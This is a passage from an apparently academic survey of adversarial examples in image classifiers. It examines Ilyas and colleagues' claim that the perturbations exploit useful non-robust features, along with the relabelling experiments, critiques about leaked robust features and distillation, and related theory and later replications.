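Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, used separate layers for natural and adversarial images only during training, with a penalty that draws the network's internal signals for the two versions of an image together. Afterwards they used the adversarial layers for every image, which avoids having to choose between the layers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, separating the layers raised a wide network's standard accuracy from 86.25% to 87.13%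 and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.17% to 47.31%. Waseda and colleagues attribute these gains to removing the mixed distribution, but their layers separate the scale and shift as well as the statistics, so the two-task hypothesis would explain the result equally well. Under either explanation, part of the network's accuracy loss came from how it was trained, because a change in training recovered some of that accuracy without reducing robustness.

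## Do adversarial perturbations carry features that predict the label?

If natural images contain non-robust features, the data itself could cause a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. In their most striking evidence for such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures with wrong labels, where only the perturbations matched the labels. These networks still classified many natural photographs correctly.

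### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions cover the case of two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as the brightness of one pixel or a score for how furry the picture looks. To make features comparable, Ilyas and colleagues rescale each one to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution 𝒟. Then:

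- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.
- It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but the second inequality fails for every γ ≥ 0.

In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the shape s is +1 or −1 and the corner pixel t is +2 or −2, so the rescaled corner feature is t/2. Both features have E[y · f(x)] = 1, the highest possible value. An attacker with a budget of 4 steps cannot change the shape, so the shape's worst-case value is still 1, but the attacker can flip the corner's sign, which lowers the corner's value to −1. The shape is therefore a robust feature, and the corner is a useful non-robust one.

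Training for accuracy alone treats the two features identically. Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted vote, which answers with the sign of b + Σ w_f · f(x), where the sum runs over its features. The simplest loss for such a classifier is

−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ] = −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ].

This loss depends on each feature only through its usefulness, E[y · f(x)]. It doesn't include the worst-case value, so training on it doesn't favor the shape over the corner. Practical losses are more complicated, but they also measure only how well the network does on natural images.

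Under adversarial training, any weight the model puts on the corner raises the loss, because the attacker can always change the corner so that it counts against the true label. The attacker has to choose one perturbation for the whole image, so this training discourages the model from relying on combinations of features that are fragile together.

These definitions cover some features that they probably should not. Suppose again that the corner is mid-grey in every natural photograph, so t = 0. The feature s + t/2 then equals s on natural photographs and predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker can reverse it by moving the corner by 4 steps. The definitions therefore classify it as useful and non-robust, even though the part that predicts the label, s, is robust and the attacker changes only t, which is useless for prediction. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that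 their experiments rule out such features as the explanation for their findings.

Usefulness is also an average, so a useful feature can be wrong about individual images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the adversarially trained one alone on 4.3%. The researchers attribute the 4.3% to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. When they filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network got 31.8% of these images right, although the same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images that both networks had classified correctly. Some of this would happen with any two networks, because networks disagree about borderline images and almost any alteration will correct some of the errors.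 Cropping 2% from the edges, for example, removed about a third of the images from the 4.3% group, but roughly as many new ones entered it.

### A training set that makes ordinary training more robust

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the training images should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Nobody knows how to list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

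1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Let g(x) be its representation of an image x, meaning the list of signals that enter its final layer.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image x₀ at random, whatever its label.
3. Adjust the pixels of x₀ by gradient descent until its representation is as close as possible to g(x). This takes 1,000 steps, and the pixels may move anywhere in the valid range.
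4. Store the result with the label y.

The final layer computes its answer from g(x) alone, so the signals in g(x) are the features the network uses. The new image has nearly the same values for those features as x. Its other features should stay as they were in x₀, which was chosen at random and so cannot predict y. This assumes that the adjustment does not change them, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check directly.

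As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both sets without any attacks, and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
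| Ordinary, on the "robust" set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the "robust" set gained some of the filter network's robustness, although it was trained without adversarial examples. Networks with architectures different from the filter's gave the same results, so the new images did not just encode one network's weights. The control images tend to look like the random starting image x₀, so most would appear mislabelled to a person, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of natural images correctly.

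The new network was much less robust on ordinary test images than on the images it trained on. At the smaller perturbation budget, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the training images, 62.49% on unseen images that had gone through the same filter, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. The first drop is a failure to generalise, and the second comes from the difference between filtered and natural images.

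Ilyas and colleagues measured robustness with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, before AutoAttack existed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the "robust" set and used AutoAttack instead. They found 18.93% robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5, not far below the original figure, but only about 12% at ℓ∞ 4/255, and concluded that changing the data is not enough to make a network robust. Ordinary training on the unmodified data still does worse, with no robustness at all at ℓ2 0.5. The choice of training images therefore affects vulnerability even when the training method stays the same, though this does not show that filtering the data can replace adversarial training.

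### Learning from wrong labels

The control set already suggests that a network can learn from patterns that people do not see, but its images could change without limit. Ilyas and colleagues therefore built two further sets in which every change stays within a small budget:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each image x with label y, choose a target class t. In the random-target set, t is equally likely to be any class, including y. In the fixed-target set, t is always the next class in the list after y.
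3. Run 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation, within the budget, that makes the ordinary network answer t.
4. Store the altered image with the label t.

In the CIFAR-10 list, "frog" comes after "dog", so the fixed-target set contains thousands of pictures that plainly show dogs and carry the label "frog". The ℓ2 budget was again 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects, it was 3, because the images are much larger. New networks trained on these sets in the ordinary way had the following accuracy on natural test images with their true labels:

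| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it covers are dogs, and a classifier that always answered "dog" could be right more than half the time. That imbalance cannot explain the 64.4% accuracy, because the fixed-target set gives every picture of a dog some other label. A network that learned only the most common training label would therefore get very few test images right.

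The new networks learned something about natural images, which they could not have done if the perturbations were just noise that happened to fool one network. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in natural images of the target class. To guard against quirks of the much-used CIFAR-10 test set, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10.1, a set of similar photographs that other researchers had collected later. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%, both better than the usual relation between scores on the two test sets would predict.

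### Why fixed targets make the stronger test

The fixed-target network has the lower accuracy, but its result is harder to attribute to robust features. With random targets, an animal's shape is unrelated to its new label before the attack, but the attack can create a slight correlation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a single robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature averages 0 among images with either label. The attack then raises it by 0.1 for every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 for every image labelled "dog". The feature now correlates weakly with the new labels, and a network could learn to classify real cats and dogs from it. Some of the random-target network's 63.3% accuracy might therefore come from robust features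 in the perturbations.

With fixed targets, a network can't learn to classify natural images correctly this way. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, an image labelled "cat" shows a dog, so the feature starts at −1. The attack can raise it only to −0.9, which still strongly indicates a dog. A network that relied on this feature would learn the swapped labels and misclassify nearly every natural image.

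The CIFAR-10 network could have relied on shape, which predicts the new label perfectly in the fixed-target set. To measure how much it did, Ilyas and colleagues also scored it against the shifted labels, counting "frog" as the right answer for a dog. Its predictions matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of test images and the true labels on 43.7%. The perturbations, which people can barely see, influenced the network more than the visible content of the pictures did.

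Another control used an adversarially trained network in step 3. Attacks on such a network cannot easily change its prediction, so they should not add strong non-robust features to the image. A new network trained on the resulting fixed-target set scored 5.8% on true labels and 65.5% on shifted ones. Without non-robust features to learn from, it learned from the shapes. With random targets, accuracy on true labels was 25.2%, lower than 63.3% but still well above chance.

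The feature s + t/2 also cannot explain the fixed-target result. An attack on this feature changes only the corner, which carries no information about the label in natural photographs. A network trained on the relabelled images could learn the useless corner or the misleading shape, but would fail on natural photographs either way.

### How a faint perturbation can hold a class

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how this learning can happen in a simple case. They consider two classes, a network with one hidden layer, and training images that are nearly at right angles to each other when treated as vectors, as high-dimensional data often are. After long enough training, the network's answer for a new image z has the same sign as

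F(z) = Σₙ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩.

The λₙ are positive weights, and ⟨xₙ, z⟩ is the inner product, which is high when z resembles the training image xₙ. The network in effect adds up the resemblance to images of class +1 and subtracts the resemblance to images of class −1. The most effective ℓ2 perturbation of length ε towards a target t is then

η = ε · t · Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ / ‖Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖.

The perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images, with positive weights for images of the target class and negative weights for the others, scaled down until it is too faint to see. It looks like noise because it blends so many images.

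For a new network trained on the relabelled images, the corresponding formula is the sum of a part from the mislabelled images and a part from the perturbations, which is a multiple of the original network's output F(z). With random targets, the contributions of the mislabelled images largely cancel out. If the test image weakly resembles all the training images, the part from the mislabelled images is at most of order d/N and the part from the perturbations is of order d/√N, where d is the number of pixel values and N the number of training images. With enough images, the part from the perturbations is much larger, and the new network makes the same predictions as the original. The argument also works for perturbations added to random static, when the new network's training set contains no natural images.

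The theory is weaker when every label is flipped, which is the case where the experiment is strongest. The mislabelled pictures then no longer cancel, so Kumano and colleagues have to assume that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features. They also do not consider whether the features in the perturbations are robust or non-robust. Their result therefore supports the claim that perturbations carry information about classes, but the claim that these features are non-robust rests on the experiments.

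### A recent repeat on medical images

The original experiments used everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-target version on five sets of small medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. They also did better than chance on the other three sets.

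Mouton and colleagues did not use fixed targets, so leaked robust features may account for part of these scores. Their second comparison avoids this problem. On the tissue slides, a network trained in the ordinary way scored 88.55%, and an adversarially trained one, which makes less use of non-robust features, scored 76.08%. When they blurred the test images, added noise or corrupted them in other ways, the ordinary network fell to 24.89%, below the adversarially trained one at 45.78%. Usefulness is defined for one data distribution 𝒟, and a feature that is useful there can reduce accuracy when the images change, even without an attacker.

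### Why adversarial examples transfer

The account offers a simple explanation of why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on different samples of the same distribution can use the same non-robust features, and both learn whatever predicts the label. A perturbation that reverses some of these features for one network therefore tends to reverse them for the other. The account also fits Mądry and colleagues' earlier finding that images built to fool a naturally trained network barely affected an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network makes little use of the features such an attack changes.

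Ilyas and colleagues derived a prediction from this explanation. Some architectures should be better than others at picking up the particular non-robust features that a ResNet-50 uses, and adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 should fool those architectures more often. They measured the two things separately for five architectures:

- To measure learning, they trained each architecture on the fixed-target set built with a ResNet-50, and recorded its accuracy on natural test images.
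- To measure transfer, they trained each architecture on the original images, and recorded how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it.

The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the fixed-target set. The pattern held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network gave the intended wrong answer, so the perturbations do not merely cause arbitrary errors in other networks. Five architectures are a small sample, but Engstrom and colleagues cite another case that fits the trend. Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing about natural images.

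But adversarial examples do not always transfer between networks that share a data distribution. Li and colleagues compared networks trained on labels with networks first trained on unlabelled images, for instance by matching two altered versions of the same picture or filling in hidden patches. In every network, a final layer trained on labels produced the answer. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks that had learned in different ways, even when the architecture was the same.

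So the training objective also determines which patterns a network learns. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. It may mean only that networks trained for different purposes use different features, which would be consistent with the explanation of transfer, since that requires only that two networks use similar features.

### When the attacker measures distance differently from the data

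Ilyas and colleagues studied non-robust features in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. They adapted it from a model that Tsipras and colleagues had used to prove that making a classifier more robust can make it less accurate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean y · μ and covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier outputs the sign of xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ.

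In this setting, there are two natural ways to measure a change in x. The attacker's limit is set in the ℓ2 norm, which treats every direction alike. The Mahalanobis distance, which is based on how the data vary, measures a change in standard deviations. The classifier is vulnerable because these measures differ. It relies heavily on coordinates that hardly vary within a class, and a tiny change to such a coordinate is large in Mahalanobis distance but still within the attacker's ℓ2 limit.

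Suppose the data have two coordinates, with class means ±(1, 0.2) and variances 1 and 0.01. The standard deviations are then 1 and 0.1, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 can move an input by 0.4 standard deviations along the first coordinate or 4 along the second.

The second coordinate predicts the label better than the first. After the rescaling that the definitions require, its usefulness is 0.89, compared with 0.71 for the first. Under worst-case perturbations, the first coordinate still has a value of 0.42, but the second falls to −0.89. The first is therefore a robust feature, and the second is useful but non-robust.

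The weights of the most accurate classifier are each mean divided by its variance, 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, so it computes x₁ + 20x₂. For class +1, this score has

- mean 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5,
- variance 1² × 1 + 20² × 0.01 = 5, and so a standard deviation of 2.24.

The classifier is right when the score is positive. Its standard accuracy is Φ(5/2.24) = Φ(2.24), or about 98.7%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The attacker lowers the score most by perturbing the input directly against the weights, which reduces the score by 0.4 × √(1² + 20²) = 8.01. Robust accuracy is then Φ((5 − 8.01)/2.24) = Φ(−1.35), or about 9%.

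A classifier that uses only x₁ has a score with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so its standard accuracy is Φ(1), about 84%. The attacker can lower the mean only to 0.6, which gives a robust accuracy of Φ(0.6), about 73%. Dropping the non-robust coordinate lowers standard accuracy by about 15 points and raises robust accuracy by 64 points.

Ilyas and colleagues prove three theorems about the general case. The first concerns the classifier from ordinary training, facing an attacker who may use a perturbation of any size but pays a price C that grows with it. Up to a constant factor, the attack raises the loss by

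Σᵢ ( Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1) )² − d,

where σ₁, …, σ_d are the variances and C exceeds 1/σᵢ for each of them. With C = 200, the variances 1 and 0.01 give an increase of 3.01. Splitting the same total variance equally, 0.505 for each coordinate, would give 0.04. For a given total, equal variances always minimise the increase, because the data's measure of distance then agrees with the attacker's up to scale.

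The second theorem describes robust training, which minimises the worst-case loss. It learns the true means but replaces the true covariance with a larger one,

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. The extra terms matter most for the coordinates with the smallest variance. In the example, with the budget of 0.4 applied to the typical length of the perturbation (a simplification that the proof also makes), the learned variances come to about 1.33 and 0.22 instead of 1 and 0.01. Robust training acts as if the second coordinate were far noisier than it really is, and so cuts its relative weight from 20 to about 1.2:

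| Classifier | Score | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | x₁ + 20x₂ | 98.7% | 8.9% |
| Second coordinate only | x₂ | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Robust training | x₁ + 1.2x₂ | 89.1% | 72.9% |
| First coordinate only | x₁ | 84.1% | 72.6% |

Robust training keeps a small weight on the second coordinate and does slightly better than dropping it. No linear classifier does much better in this example. The highest possible robust accuracy is about 74.3%, and the classifier that reaches it has 86.7% standard accuracy.

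The third theorem concerns the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. Other researchers had noticed that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks. The theorem shows that, for the least favourable choice of means, robust training brings the gradient closer to the line joining the two class means. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line shrinks from 76 degrees to 39.

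The second coordinate is the more reliable sign of the class, and it counts as non-robust only because the attacker measures distance with the ℓ2 norm. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon, since people choose a notion of similarity that the network need not follow. On their view, robust training imposes a human preference about which features the network uses. They add that as long as a network relies on features people cannot interpret, no explanation of its answers can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

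### What the authors do not claim

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that useful non-robust features exist and that standard attacks exploit them, so networks would still be vulnerable if every bug were removed. This claim is weaker than the title suggests. Engstrom and colleagues state that they never meant to rule out adversarial examples that come from bugs, such as overfitting to a limited sample, and they accept Nakkiran's non-transferable examples as a real case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as outside the theory.

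They also do not claim that the dataset is the only cause. A dataset may contain a non-robust feature that only some architectures can learn, and the poor transfer between networks trained in different ways suggests that the training objective also matters.

Ilyas and colleagues also discuss the theory that robust classifiers need more training data than classifiers that are only accurate. They think this follows naturally from their own account, since a network that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image. They are less convinced that high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable, because researchers can train reasonably robust networks on the same images. They also doubt that the near-linearity of networks fully explains adversarial examples, because less linear networks have not proved more robust.

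The relabelling experiments do not show how common each kind of adversarial example is. The 43.7% score comes from a whole training set of perturbations, and a network could reach it even if many of them carried no useful feature.

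## Are the non-robust features real, or products of the experiment?

A network trained on adversarially altered images with wrong labels, such as dogs labelled "frog", still classified 43.7% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it must have learned from something other than the visible objects. Ilyas and colleagues say that it learned non-robust features of natural images. Critics have suggested that the attack may have added some robust features to the images, that the new network may only have copied the network used to alter them, or that non-robust features may help only networks that learn from labels.

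### How much robust signal leaks into the perturbations

An attack on randomly relabelled images can shift robust features slightly towards the new label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could learn from these shifts. Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten outputs, one per class, as features. Each output is a weighted sum of pixels, so Goh could calculate exactly how far an attacker can move it, and confirmed that the features withstand ℓ2 perturbations of 0.25. Goh then trained a second linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only these ten features.

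It scored 23.5% on natural test images after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. Guessing would give 10%. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but the random-target network of Ilyas and colleagues scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10. The ten robust features therefore recover 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, about a quarter.

Goh calls this a weak lower bound, because more complicated robust features could leak too. But the bound measures what a network could have learned from the leak, which may not be what the deep network learned. Goh also checked robustness at only half the budget of the original attack, so some of these features might count as non-robust at the full budget of 0.5.

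With fixed targets, there is no sign of a leak. The robust features still point to the old label, so the score falls below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in this version, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed it with possible leaks in mind.

Fixed targets are therefore the fairer test, and results with them vary a lot. Kumano and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They also tried an ℓ0 budget, which limits the number of pixels that the attack may change. Accuracy on natural test images was:

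| Data | ℓ2, random | ℓ2, fixed | ℓ∞, random | ℓ∞, fixed | ℓ0, random | ℓ0, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 0.71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% | 10.5% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% | 54.9% | 16.8% |

The original finding holds on CIFAR-10 for both usual norms. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget, it disappears when the targets are fixed rather than random, so a high random-target score is poor evidence by itself that useful non-robust features exist. MNIST may still have such features, because a network trained with fixed targets can learn the misleading digit instead.

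The medical study by Mouton and colleagues has this weakness, because it used only random targets. Its five tasks come from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, and cover tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. For each task, Mouton and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD to alter the training images that an ordinary network classified correctly, then trained a new network on the altered images and their target labels. They searched extensively for good training settings for both networks.

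The new networks performed better than chance on all five tasks. Doubling the budget to 8/255 raised some scores slightly and lowered others by more, but the networks stayed well above chance. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, their accuracy was at most 0.04%. This fits the claim that they had learned fragile features, but it doesn't rule out that some robust features leaked in. Networks trained on the original images did just as badly under the attack, and they surely use some robust features.

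Their comparison with adversarially trained networks does not rely on relabelled images. Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on all five tasks, by about 2 to 12 points. On the retinal scans, it fell from 82.90% to 72.60%. Adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, so the features it suppresses may not account for the whole drop.

### Two ways to build a useful feature that is not robust

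In a companion comment, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for concrete cases. Take a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, f(x) = aᵀx / σₐ, where the data have mean zero and σₐ is the standard deviation of aᵀx. Its value under attack splits into two parts:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / σₐ.

The first part is the feature's usefulness. The second is the damage the attacker can do, where ‖a‖* is the largest change in the sum per unit of budget. ‖a‖* is the length of a for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of the absolute values of the weights for an ℓ∞ budget.

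Goh applied the formula to trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, using the main patterns of variation in the images as features. Patterns of fine detail were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no pattern was both very useful and very fragile. Goh had to combine patterns to construct such features.

One construction adds up many weak features. Suppose each of 900 pixels averages 1 step brighter than mid-grey in pictures of trucks and 1 step darker in pictures of frogs, varying independently with a standard deviation of 10 steps. A single pixel identifies the class correctly only 54% of the time. The pixels' differences from mid-grey add up to an average of +900 for trucks and −900 for frogs, with a standard deviation of 300, so the sign of the sum is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every pixel by 2 steps can shift the sum by 1,800, which reverses these averages. After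 rescaling, the sum's usefulness is 0.95 without an attack and −0.95 under attack. Goh considers this kind of feature closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other construction contaminates a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, as in the earlier example of an animal's shape mixed with a meaningless corner pixel. Goh considers the definition flawed because it admits such mixtures, and knows of no concise definition that separates the two constructions. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point, but added that such mixtures could not have produced their fixed-target result.

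### Is the new network only copying the old one?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for just two passes through the data, which gave it 63.1% accuracy on test images, then used it to label the 50,000 training images and discarded the ones it labelled correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered images, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the natural test set.

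In a second test, Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits, where it reached 99.1% accuracy, and used it to label the clothing in Fashion-MNIST, so that a dress might be labelled an "8". A new network trained on the labelled clothing classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. This rose to 94.5% when Wallace normalised the clothing images with the mean and variance of MNIST.

Wallace explains these results as a form of distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they carry information that a new network can use to partly reconstruct the original. On this view, the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are another case of learning from a network's errors, and the perturbations are not essential.

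Engstrom and colleagues replied that their own hypothesis is that the new networks copy the original network's features. The new networks often had a different architecture from the original, so they could not have copied its weights. A half-trained network might treat a green background as a sign of a frog and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that picture learns to associate green with frogs, which helps on the test set because the association holds there. If the original network had relied on patterns that do not hold in natural images, the new network would have been a poor classifier.

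In another demonstration, Wallace scattered 32 points at random in a square, gave them random labels, and trained a small network to fit them all. A new network trained only on adversarial examples of these points, with the wrong labels that the first network gave them, recovered 23 of the 32 original labels. No feature can predict random labels for fresh points, so the new network had only copied what the first had memorised. Learning from adversarial examples therefore shows that they carry information about the network that mislabelled them. In the image experiments, the new network also works on natural test images that neither network trained on, which is the evidence that this information concerns real features.

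Wallace's main experiment also does not show whether the copied features are fragile. A green background is a robust feature that was already in the picture. In the fixed-target set, by contrast, anything the new network learns about the true classes must come from a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.5, while the rest of the picture points to a different class.

A network's wrong labels also vary in how informative they are. Engstrom and colleagues note that other researchers could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Similarly, a new network learned almost nothing from Nakkiran's non-transferable adversarial examples.

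### When a network can learn from perturbations alone

The first mathematical theory of this kind of learning, described in the previous section, needed conditions that real training seldom meets. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced most of them with one new requirement, a very wide network:

| | Earlier theory | Wide-network theory |
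|---|---|---|
| Training images | Nearly at right angles to each other | Any |
| Attack | Aimed at an idealised class boundary | One ordinary gradient step |
| ℓ2 budget | Shrinks as the training set grows | Any |
| Training time | Infinite | Any |
| Neurons in the hidden layer | Any number | Grows with d², where d is the number of pixel values |

Both theories cover two classes and a network with a single trained hidden layer. In a wide enough network, training hardly changes any one neuron, which researchers call lazy training. Almost every neuron that was on for a given image at the start is still on at the end, and this makes the trained network simple enough to analyse. With the simplest loss, the gradient that the attacker follows at image xₙ points along

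(T/N) · Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + ξₙ,

where T is the training time, N the number of training images and ξₙ a remainder. The attacker moves along this direction to reach class +1 and against it to reach class −1. For neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative, Φ(xₙ, xₖ) is the probability that a random neuron is on for both images, so training images similar to xₙ get more weight. The length of the sum can grow in proportion to T and √d, while the length of the remainder hardly grows at all. After long training on large images, the perturbation can be almost entirely a blend of training images.

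A new network then trains only on the perturbations and their target labels, without any natural images. Kumano and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it gives the same answer as the original network for an image z when three conditions hold. They state the main result for random targets and the simplest loss, and also prove a more general version. The conditions concern the leading part of each network's score, which is what remains after dropping small terms:

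1. The leading part of the original network's score for z is clearly different from zero.
2. So is the leading part of the new network's score. Its size must exceed about 1/T + (√d/ε)(1/T′ + 1/√N), where T′ is the new network's training time.
3. The two leading parts have the same sign.

If ε grows in proportion to √d, the thresholds stay roughly constant while the scores can grow with d. More pixels therefore make the first two conditions easier to meet, which fits the success of the experiments on images. A larger budget, more images and longer training help only up to a point. The third condition is the main difficulty, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Kumano and colleagues show that this condition holds if z consistently resembles the training images of one class more than those of the other, but it can fail if the resemblances are mixed. A similar theorem covers perturbations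 added to natural images, though it needs more training examples.

The theory requires very wide networks for real images, but about 100 hidden neurons were enough in a test on synthetic data with 100 dimensions. A bigger limitation is that the theory's only features are the raw training images, whereas deep networks are thought to use higher-level patterns. The theorems also cover only whether the new network agrees with the original, not whether the original is right, so they support Wallace's account of copying as much as they support Ilyas and colleagues' account.

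Experiments with random static give mixed support. In tests of their earlier theory, Kumano and colleagues added perturbations to static and trained networks on the resulting images. These networks classified between 26% and 33% of natural images correctly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, well above the 10% expected from guessing, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that static may differ too much from photographs for the network to extract anything that works on them.

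### Features that help one kind of training

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a network learn from labels, but argue that a real feature should also be useful in other kinds of training. They tested three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar internal signals for altered versions of the same picture and different signals for different pictures. Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

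To build a non-robust training set, they took a random picture and changed it, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network's internal signals for it were close to those for a second picture. The altered picture then took the second picture's label. They built a "robust" set in the same way from an adversarially trained network, but with no limit on the changes. Each method trained a network on each set, and a linear final layer then learned the labels. Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy on natural test images by the accuracy that the same method reaches with the original training images. A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost. Li and colleagues report these ratios:

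| Training set | Masked modelling | Contrastive | Diffusion | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. On both datasets, the non-robust set is far less useful to the three methods that work without labels. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a meaningless mark that someone adds to pictures to make a model give a chosen answer.

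However, the comparison puts the non-robust set at a disadvantage. The changes to the robust images had no limit, so those images can look like their new class, while the non-robust images still look like the random pictures they began as. A network that learns without labels will mostly learn what is visible, and the final layer then has to match those visible patterns to labels that do not fit them. For example, a network that learns by filling in hidden patches gains little from representing a change of about 2 steps per pixel value, even if that change predicts the label well.

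Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem in another experiment. They attacked networks trained without labels and started from random static, so no misleading picture was present. A new contrastive network trained on perturbations from a contrastive network classified 60.02% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly. On the same perturbations, a network trained with labels reached only 18.71%, and networks trained with the other two label-free methods reached 10.09% and 13.66%. Perturbations from diffusion and masked-modelling networks also worked best for their own method, at 31.08% and 22.19%. Non-robust features therefore seem to depend on the kind of training. But each kind of training has some non-robust features of its own, and the contrastive network's 60.02% is hard to explain if the perturbations contained nothing from natural images.

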